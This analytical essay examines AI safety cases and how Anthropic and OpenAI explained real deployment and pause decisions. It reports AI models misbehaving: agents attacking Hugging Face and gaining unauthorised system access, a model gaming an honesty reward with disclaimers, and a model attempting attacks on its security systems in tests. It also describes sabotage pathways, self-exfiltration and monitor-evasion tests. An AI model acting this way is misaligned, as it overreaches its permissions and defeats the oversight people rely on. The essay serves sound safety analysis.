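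The same paper uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A safety case can therefore show that one option is acceptable even when the developer has a better one. A fixed limit can also rule out the better option, as the strict if-then rule did in the invented decision. If the developer accepts no more than a 3 percent risk, its safety case for deploying now, at 4 percent, fails even when the rival is so likely to go first that waiting is more dangerous.

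The developer could write a second case, for waiting, that counts the danger from the rival's system. Since waiting carries a 2 percent risk if the developer finishes its safety work and 6 percent if the rival goes first, this case meets a 3 percent limit only if the rival's chance of going first is 25 percent or less. The table shows the verdicts on both cases under two different limits:

| Chance that the rival goes first | Risk of waiting | Verdicts, 3% limit | Verdicts, 5% limit | Safer option |
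|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8% | Only waiting passes | Both pass | Wait |
| 40% | 3.6% | Neither passes | Both pass | Wait |
| 80% | 5.2% | Neither passes | Only deploying passes | Deploy |

In four of the six combinations, the verdicts don't settle the choice. A reader of both cases could settle it by comparing the two risk figures, but that comparison is itself step-by-step reasoning about the decision, and the pass mark doesn't require it.

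A safety case's verdict can also change even though the right choice stays the same. Bowman noted that work outside the company, such as hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattack, can feed into a safety case. Suppose such work cuts every risk in the example by a quarter. Deploying now then carries a 3 percent risk and just passes. But waiting is still safer whenever the rival's chance of going first is below 50 percent, as before, because the work cuts the risk from the rival's system by a quarter too.

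British safety law comes closer to comparing options. Operators of hazardous plant generally have to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A developer under that rule would have to show more than that a 4 percent risk is tolerable. It would also have to explain why it had not taken six more months to reduce the risk to 2 percent, and it might cite the danger from the rival. A safety case that included this explanation would nearly be a decision walk-through. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues doesn't include one, because it takes the acceptable level of risk as given.

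A good reason to leave rivals out of a safety case is that any developer can say they are worse, and the claim is hard to check. At an 80 percent chance that the rival goes first, deploying now is the safer choice only if the rival's system carries a risk above 4.5 percent. A developer that believes this risk is 6 percent when it is really 4.4 percent will deploy when it should have waited. A fixed limit on the developer's own risk rules out this excuse even when it is true, and a safety case about the developer's own system contains no evidence on whether rivals are worse.

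### The Nimrod and its safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The government's contractors and officials had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that competent work on the case would have exposed the fire hazard and prevented the loss. The people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been in service for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork.

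Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who write a safety case to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe, which is how engineers traditionally look for hazards.

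The usual reply is to add a reviewer who argues against the case. Clymer and colleagues proposed a separate "risk case" for this purpose, and the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case found serious gaps by arguing against it. Haddon-Cave, too, wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended making them shorter and easier to use. He also suggested renaming them "risk cases" to keep people focused on the danger.

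Haddon-Cave's inquiry also shows how the reply can fail. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, but the inquiry found that the adviser had approved the work without checking it properly. A reviewer therefore needs time, access and a reason to look for flaws.

Confirmation bias is a weak reason to prefer walk-throughs to safety cases, since an author who has already made the decision can slant either one. A walk-through has a small advantage because it must describe the rejected options, so a reader can at least ask whether the author treated them fairly.

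### If there is little time

Greenblatt raised a more practical difficulty in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025). A high-assurance case would show that a powerful system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He did not expect companies to have the science or the security for such a case if AI overtakes the best human experts within a few years. He also doubted that they would pause until they had both.

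*Putting up Bumpers*, which proposes repeated audits and retraining, largely concedes the point about science. Bowman expected developers' understanding of alignment to resemble present-day machine-learning engineering more than aerospace engineering, so that they "won't be very confident" in what they are doing. Aviation engineers write their safety cases with a much better understanding of why their machines fail. Bowman suggested having researchers build deliberately misaligned models and try to get them past every audit. If one gets through, the developer knows that its audits are inadequate, but it learns much less if none does, because there are far more possible misaligned models than anyone can build.

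Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1 percent as an example of a risk limit. In the invented decision, deploying now carries forty times that risk, and deploying after six more months of work would still carry twenty times the limit. No safety case would pass under that limit, so the developer would have to stop indefinitely or ignore the verdict.

A developer could instead write a more modest safety case that puts the risk at 4 percent, explains the estimate and lists what could make it wrong. This would be useful to a board, and a developer could produce it on a short timeline. But it wouldn't give the board a verdict, so the board would still have to compare that 4 percent with the risks of the alternatives. Under time pressure, then, the developer would still need the comparison that the safety case was supposed to replace.

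### A case for each moment

A safety case describes one system in one setting, whereas Magma faced a series of decisions, each of which affected the next. Dynamic safety cases partly address this, because a developer can use them to detect when an old conclusion no longer holds.

In one version of the invented decision, the developer can check on its rival after three months. A developer that has a 3 percent limit and updates its safety case every month will see the case pass at that point and deploy, for an average risk of 3.6 percent. Deploying at the start gives 4 percent, and the best policy, which takes account of the rival before deciding, gives 3.2 percent. The updated case therefore achieves half of the possible improvement. It misses the rest because the developer learns from a passing verdict that it may deploy, but not whether to keep going.

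Bowman's set of best-guess safety cases is a better answer because it covers situations the company has not reached yet. The set would be close to a full policy if he had also explained, for each situation, what the company would do if the safety case failed.

### OpenAI's cases for training

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, addresses the decision to start or continue a reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In such a run, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July, so a safety case written just before release would have come too late. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

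OpenAI called rigorous safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases for AI could match those in aviation or nuclear power yet, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would turn the guidelines into rules.

A case has to cover three technical subjects, which Bu Shuqing set out in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn:

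- **Alignment during training.** Staff and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating. The developer also tracks whether the model notices that it is under test and behaves differently.
- **Containment.** The developer secures both the closed environment in which the model runs and the infrastructure around it, has teams attack them, and keeps records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter.
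- **Monitoring.** Monitors have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

The guidelines also keep a model's written reasoning away from the automated graders that score the model, so that training does not teach it to evade monitoring. Karnofsky gave Magma nearly the same advice about tools that read a model's internal state.

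OpenAI's process for judging a case addresses Leveson's worry. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent with an independent assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research division, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the case, and Bu reported that this counts in performance reviews. Oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI is to immediately carry out a plan for pausing all the affected runs.

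Separate vetoes make it easy to stop a run. If three reviewers, judging independently, would each block half of all dangerous runs and a tenth of the acceptable ones, together they would block about 88 percent of the dangerous runs and 27 percent of the acceptable ones. That is a good tradeoff if delay does little harm. But if a reckless rival is close, blocking acceptable runs may itself be dangerous, and none of the three reviewers is responsible for estimating that danger.

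Neither Bu's report nor the outline of the guidelines in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter includes a comparison with other ways of training the model or an estimate of what rivals would do during a delay. Both describe a pause as the response to a failed case, but neither describes it as an option to weigh beforehand.

### Responses, and what OpenAI did next

Mowshowitz thought the guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice if the company carried them out in full. He wanted more people to hold vetoes, including the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision did not rest with one level of management. He also wanted OpenAI to count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. He distrusted listing risks and answering each one, since a very capable system may do something that is not on the list. He did not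 think the guidelines as a whole would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quoted, objected that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to limit incidents. He thought OpenAI should have to guarantee, before it trains at all, that it will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. Mowshowitz was willing to accept some expected damage if it was limited and OpenAI paid for it, but he did not extend this to unlimited damage. Heelan's rule is stricter than OpenAI's, but it also sets a bar for only one option.

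Mowshowitz's advice to Anthropic in the same post is a useful contrast. He thought Anthropic had a clear lead and could hold back its next top models until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or somebody else caught up. In a few sentences, and without evidence about any model's safety, he names the company that has to choose, says what it knows about its rivals, recommends an option and gives the conditions that would change his recommendation.

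In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described judging at each stage whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgments, which leaves open how often it does. In one passage, OpenAI attributes its decision to train frontier models without live internet access to the present state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so a reader can tell which developments might reverse the decision. The company also became better able to act when a safety case fails. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a new control system can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order.

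OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, and said their work would complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz described the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, with a team of six for four months, will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
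- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Together these would support much of an argument that a model is trustworthy. Another assessor, Transluce, will see safety case documents and judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. In a second stage, planned for early 2027, Transluce would receive information on how test results affect release decisions. This is the closest any of these arrangements comes to covering the reasoning that links a safety case to a decision.

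Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. This is a serious omission because the Nimrod's adviser failed at much the same task.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, made a related appeal. OpenAI had dismissed the three safety researchers in October, on grounds the letter disputes. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise on outside auditors and warned that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. If models keep getting harder to monitor, each new safety case will rest on weaker monitoring evidence than the last, and monitoring is the part of the argument OpenAI relies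 on most while it is unsure of a model's alignment.

### Rivals in a separate document

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards for the industry, according to the Greek technology publication InfoCom in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Each company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed a set level of capability. OpenAI argued that companies could then keep developing stronger models without penalizing the more careful companies. It noted that it had paused its own training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position.

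A shared standard would remove the main fault of the fixed limit. Suppose a 3 percent limit also binds the rival in the invented decision. Waiting then carries a risk of at most 3 percent if the rival deploys first, and 2 percent if it does not. Deploying now carries a 4 percent risk, so the developer should wait in either case. It can rule out deploying now from its own safety case alone, without estimating what the rival will do.

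This depends on being able to tell whether rivals comply. OpenAI wanted to base the capability levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Until somebody settles these questions, a developer with a finished safety case still has to judge its rivals for itself.

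### The safety case on the five elements

The scores below are for a well-made safety case, of the kind OpenAI and Bowman describe, applied to the decision whether to go ahead with a powerful system or hold it back.

| Element | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | Yes | Bowman names the board, and OpenAI names the leaders who hold vetoes |
| What it knows, including about rivals | Partly | The evidence on the developer's own system is far more thorough than in any of the plans, but rivals are missing |
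| Options | Partly | The case concerns one option, with a pause as the fallback |
| Comparison of results | No | The case measures one option against a limit |
| Choice, and what would change it | Partly | The verdict permits or forbids the option, and new evidence about the system can overturn it, but news about a rival cannot |

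## What developers wrote when they faced real decisions

From May 2025 onwards, Anthropic and OpenAI faced decisions much like those in the plans. They released models that they could not show to be below a danger threshold, stopped and restarted training, and in one case held back a new model. They publicly explained many of these choices soon afterwards. Readers can check these explanations, as they can the plans, for step-by-step reasoning, and can also check whether an earlier company rule had already settled the decision.

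### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its Level 3 safeguards, which its policy required for models above its weapons threshold. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed that threshold, and the company explained its decision in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold, but it had improved at tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons. After launching it, Anthropic decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet found that the model needed them. Anthropic wanted to have the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use.

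Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic released the model while still assessing it, and noted that determining a model's status takes longer the closer the model comes to a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less, and Anthropic did not think it approached the threshold.

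The policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so the inconclusive tests were enough to determine which safeguards Opus 4 needed. Yet Anthropic described adopting them as a proactive decision that the policy allowed. That description is partly right, because Anthropic's earlier judgment meant that it had the safeguards ready at launch. Without that preparation, it might have had to delay the model.

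Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Neither of its two reasons for acting early concerned rivals, and it did not compare releasing the model with waiting until the assessment was complete.

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar choice about ChatGPT agent, a model that can do research, operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI rated the model "High" in biology and chemistry in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). It gives this rating to models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that this model could.

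OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been on the cusp of the rating, and that several small improvements can together move a model past a threshold. This is a good reason for caution, because a company that compares each model only with the one before might never see an improvement large enough to act on.

ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that require a thorough literature search, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. But it did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about virology experiments.

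OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended the High rating and then found the safeguards sufficient. The company argued that a malicious user would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, and would therefore need a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards. OpenAI thought such methods would be hard to find, noted that it might ban people who tried, and expected that it could discover and respond to any that became public.

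The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but acknowledged that people might find more after release. OpenAI also gave non-biologists quizzes about producing dangerous biological agents. Their scores with ChatGPT agent were close to their scores with only search engines and similar resources, but the study could detect only a large effect and could have missed a smaller one.

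OpenAI came closest to discussing rivals when it listed unexpectedly capable public models among the developments that could change its view of the threat. It promised to revisit its assumptions, but gave no condition for lifting the High rating. Fortune (2025) quoted a staff member's public comment that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", which suggests the company had considered and rejected that option. A critic complained in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI had not said whether it claimed to have the security controls that go with a High rating, and had said nothing about misalignment. OpenAI later used the same precautionary reasoning for gpt-5-thinking.

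Both companies could act without proof because unnecessary safeguards would do them fairly little harm. Anthropic expected some wrongly blocked requests and a moderate increase in computing costs. Suppose a company loses 1 unit by using safeguards and 50 by releasing a dangerous model without them. If the safeguards work, the company should use them whenever it thinks the model has more than a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. Rivals don't affect this calculation because the safeguards were ready and did not delay the release. If the safeguards had taken another six months to build, both companies would have faced a decision much more like the invented one.

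### From evidence to a level of risk

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for the kind of argument that Anthropic expected to need for stronger models. Sam Bowman had written *The Checklist*, and the colleagues included Holden Karnofsky. They assessed sabotage, which they defined as misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They called it a risk report instead of a safety case because they were estimating the existing risk, not arguing that it had reached a level set in advance.

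Anthropic (2025) based the argument on three general claims about Claude Opus 4:

1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

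Part of the evidence came from tests. In one, Opus 4 had to complete a harmless main task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the side task. When it reasoned at length before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. The developer also considered whether the model could have produced the evidence for each claim by deception, and thought this highly unlikely.

They then examined nine pathways by which the model could cause harm, such as planting flaws in code, poisoning the training data of future models, or copying itself out of the company. For each, they judged how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, Anthropic's ability to catch it, and anything specific to the pathway. They found the general claims more reassuring about long, secret plans than about single acts. They were least able to rule out that the model would leak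 proprietary information to harm Anthropic, but this pathway was also the furthest from a catastrophe.

They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible", and could not agree on a probability. A board could not replace the 4 percent in the invented decision with "very low" and then compare it with the risk of waiting.

No decision depended on this report. Opus 4 had been public for months and had not reached the capability that would have required such an argument, and the report did not cover Anthropic's newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. But the exercise did support later changes to training meant to keep a model's written reasoning faithful to its actual reasoning. Anthropic also listed what its conclusion relied on, including the model's limited abilities and similarity to earlier models, and warned that the risk could rise substantially if any of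 these no longer held.

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report, internal documents and interviews with key employees for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The reviewers agreed that the risk was low but listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. They thought Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of misaligned reasoning by something like instinct, without writing it down where the tests would detect it. They also wanted Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what finding would change the conclusion.

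In February 2026, Anthropic also judged the sabotage risk from its newer Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible. METR agreed, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about the risk, but nobody has it before a release, so a board deciding whether to deploy a comparable new model would have to rely more heavily on the weak claims.

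Anthropic's 2026 policy made regular risk reports mandatory. The company's February *Risk Report* (2026) deals with one danger at a time, describing how the harm could happen, which models are relevant, and how those models behave and what they can do. It argues in one section that there is a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

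METR reviewed that section and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that a survey about the model's use provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and METR's own research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. The conclusion could still be true, but a decision-maker would have little reason to rely on it.

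In its next report, in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic also retroactively changed its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, after finding an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block dangerous answers. It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because the best tests had become too easy for the models.

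The classifier gap shows that a company can choose the right safeguards as a precaution and then fail to notice for almost a year that they are incomplete. Outside review might find such gaps sooner, but it remains limited. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the August report. METR cautioned in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its pilot assessment of several companies was not designed to hold them firmly to account, although the companies had no right to approve the publication.

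### OpenAI pauses, restarts and releases Astra

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research clusters if the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed this work piece by piece under stricter controls.

A second concern arose within weeks, when OpenAI tested Astra, an unreleased model, and decided on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for cyber capabilities. A model at that level can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and through Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security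 requirements and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent.

Here OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework, which defines the Critical level. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI gave the model the stricter treatment before it was certain. But the framework explains only part of the response. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and it had no part in the Hugging Face incident, so the models that attacked Hugging Face had not reached that threshold. On 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

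The same post described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, have teams attack them, and extend its monitoring. It admitted that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Monitoring alone added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI did not say how much it thought the pause had reduced the risk, or compare the pause with a shorter or longer one.

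OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. On 18 August it wanted to do smaller runs first, to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run ten days later. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It also reported good results from tests of Astra, but did not say which evidence had been enough to restart a run intended for Astra's successors.

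One of those tests gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted an attack in 56 percent of runs without its normal safeguards, whereas Astra never did. How reassuring this is depends partly on the number of runs, since a model that misbehaves 3 percent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 runs without misbehaving. It also depends on whether recognising a test changes Astra's behaviour.

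By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It still planned to release the model because it believed its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. In a test of attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also planned to monitor the released model's reasoning and actions, and to automatically stop potentially unauthorised activity.

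OpenAI released Astra but at first restricted its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to offer them later to more people who defend computer systems. It explained the trade-off: defenders need the same abilities as attackers, and the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Bowman had recommended something similar in *The Checklist* for a company that was not confident enough to release a model to everyone.

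None of the three OpenAI posts weighs what rivals might do during a delay. A company can make a good case for a brief pause to fix a known fault without saying much about its rivals, but it needs to say more if it holds a model back indefinitely. In the invented decision, deploying now carries a 4 percent risk and letting the rival go first carries 6 percent. If two weeks of repairs lower the developer's own risk to 3 percent, pausing is safer unless the rival has more than a one in three chance of deploying in that time. A developer may be able to rule that out with very little information. But if the repairs lower the risk only to 3.9 percent, pausing is riskier than deploying now once the rival's chance of deploying in those two weeks exceeds about 5 percent.

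OpenAI paused training again in September, after the Astra announcement, and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz covered the withdrawal under the title *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If insufficient alignment was the reason, a capability threshold alone does not explain the decision, because OpenAI had been willing to release a model that it rated Critical. The difference would then be how far the company trusted the new model's behaviour.

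When OpenAI proposed shared safety standards for the industry, it mentioned that pausing had hurt its competitive position. Mentioning this drawback is not the same as estimating whether pausing made a catastrophe less likely overall.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had incidents of its own that summer, when its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In one set of cases, this happened because a third party's test environment had internet access by mistake. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had responded by pausing outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly pausing its own, and suspending training in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

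The post gives fairly specific conditions for restarting. Before restarting, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation, and asked outside testers to follow new rules. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were to stay closed until people had reviewed them or an improved classifier was ready. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic was still only planning an independent review with METR when it announced that testing would resume.

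Anthropic had also slowed down before these incidents. In February it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. It discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training environments that had produced the behaviour. Bowman had proposed almost exactly this procedure in *Putting up Bumpers*.

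By April, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and faults were building up. Some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The company froze changes to its production environments for about a month and required each repaired environment to pass a new review, which flagged problems in more than 10 percent of them. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

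Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, but Anthropic did not publish the criteria.

The company later tested what might have happened without its checks. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that flawed environments can produce dangerous behaviour, but not that they caused the summer's incidents, and Anthropic thought they were at most part of the cause. Still, the experiment comes closer than anything else in these accounts to comparing options,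 because it gives some idea of what the company would have risked by not acting.

Anthropic addressed competition with rivals by distinguishing two meanings of "pacing". Within a company, it means putting safety before speed when the two conflict. Across the industry, it means preventing a race in which everyone lowers their standards, and Anthropic wanted a lawful and verifiable way to do this as soon as possible. Anthropic did not say whether its view of competitors had affected the length of its own pauses.

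### Conduct compared with the plans

The table shows what each company said prompted its decisions, whether it discussed rivals, and what it said would end or reverse the measure.

| Decision | What prompted it | Rivals | What would end or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | A threshold that Anthropic could not rule out, and an earlier decision to prepare | Not among its reasons | Finding that the model is below the threshold |
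| High rating for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Judgment that small improvements had added up | Only as a possible change in the threat | A general promise to revisit assumptions |
| Anthropic's rollback and freeze, February and April 2026 | Faults that it found during training | Not mentioned | Repaired environments that pass review |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August 2026 | An incident and a possible Critical rating | Not mentioned | Stronger safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
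| Anthropic's pauses, summer 2026 | Incidents | Only as a matter for industry-wide coordination | New monitoring, isolation and testing rules |
| Restricted release of Astra, September 2026 | Judgment that the safeguards were sufficient for a Critical model | Not mentioned | No specific condition |

Thresholds mattered most in determining which safeguards a company applied to a model it intended to release, and both companies acted before they were sure that a model had crossed one. Incidents and faults in training led to most of the pauses. Developers had to use judgment throughout, because no published rule specified how much evidence was enough to restart a run or release a model rated Critical.

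Anthropic's 2026 pauses followed problems with its own models. Anthropic did not attribute them to the commitments in its policy that can require a delay, which depend on competitors. The pauses fit better with the policy's looser statement that the company would strongly consider pausing in situations outside those commitments.

In some respects, the explanations contain more reasoning about decisions than the goal lists do. They concern a real choice, give evidence about a particular system, and often include a condition for resuming work. OpenAI's account of Astra also describes an intermediate option and its drawbacks. But the companies seldom compared the expected results of their options, and none of the explanations estimates the risk of waiting. Clymer's playbook and the roadmap for a company with a short lead do much more of both, even though they were written without an unreleased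 model to examine.

It is also hard to tell whether the plans influenced what the companies did. Bowman works at Anthropic, and the company's rollback closely resembles his procedure, but engineers commonly return to an earlier version when something goes wrong. Anthropic had been building tools to detect cheating since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before he published the procedure.

A handful of cases from two companies cannot settle what caused these decisions. The companies chose which decisions to explain and wrote the explanations themselves, usually after acting and sometimes after they knew the outcome. They had good reasons to emphasise caution and to leave out commercial pressure, legal advice and estimates of their rivals. The causes also overlap. OpenAI's August measures followed both the Hugging Face attack and the first evidence that Astra might be Critical, so its account cannot show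 how long it would have paused after only one of them.
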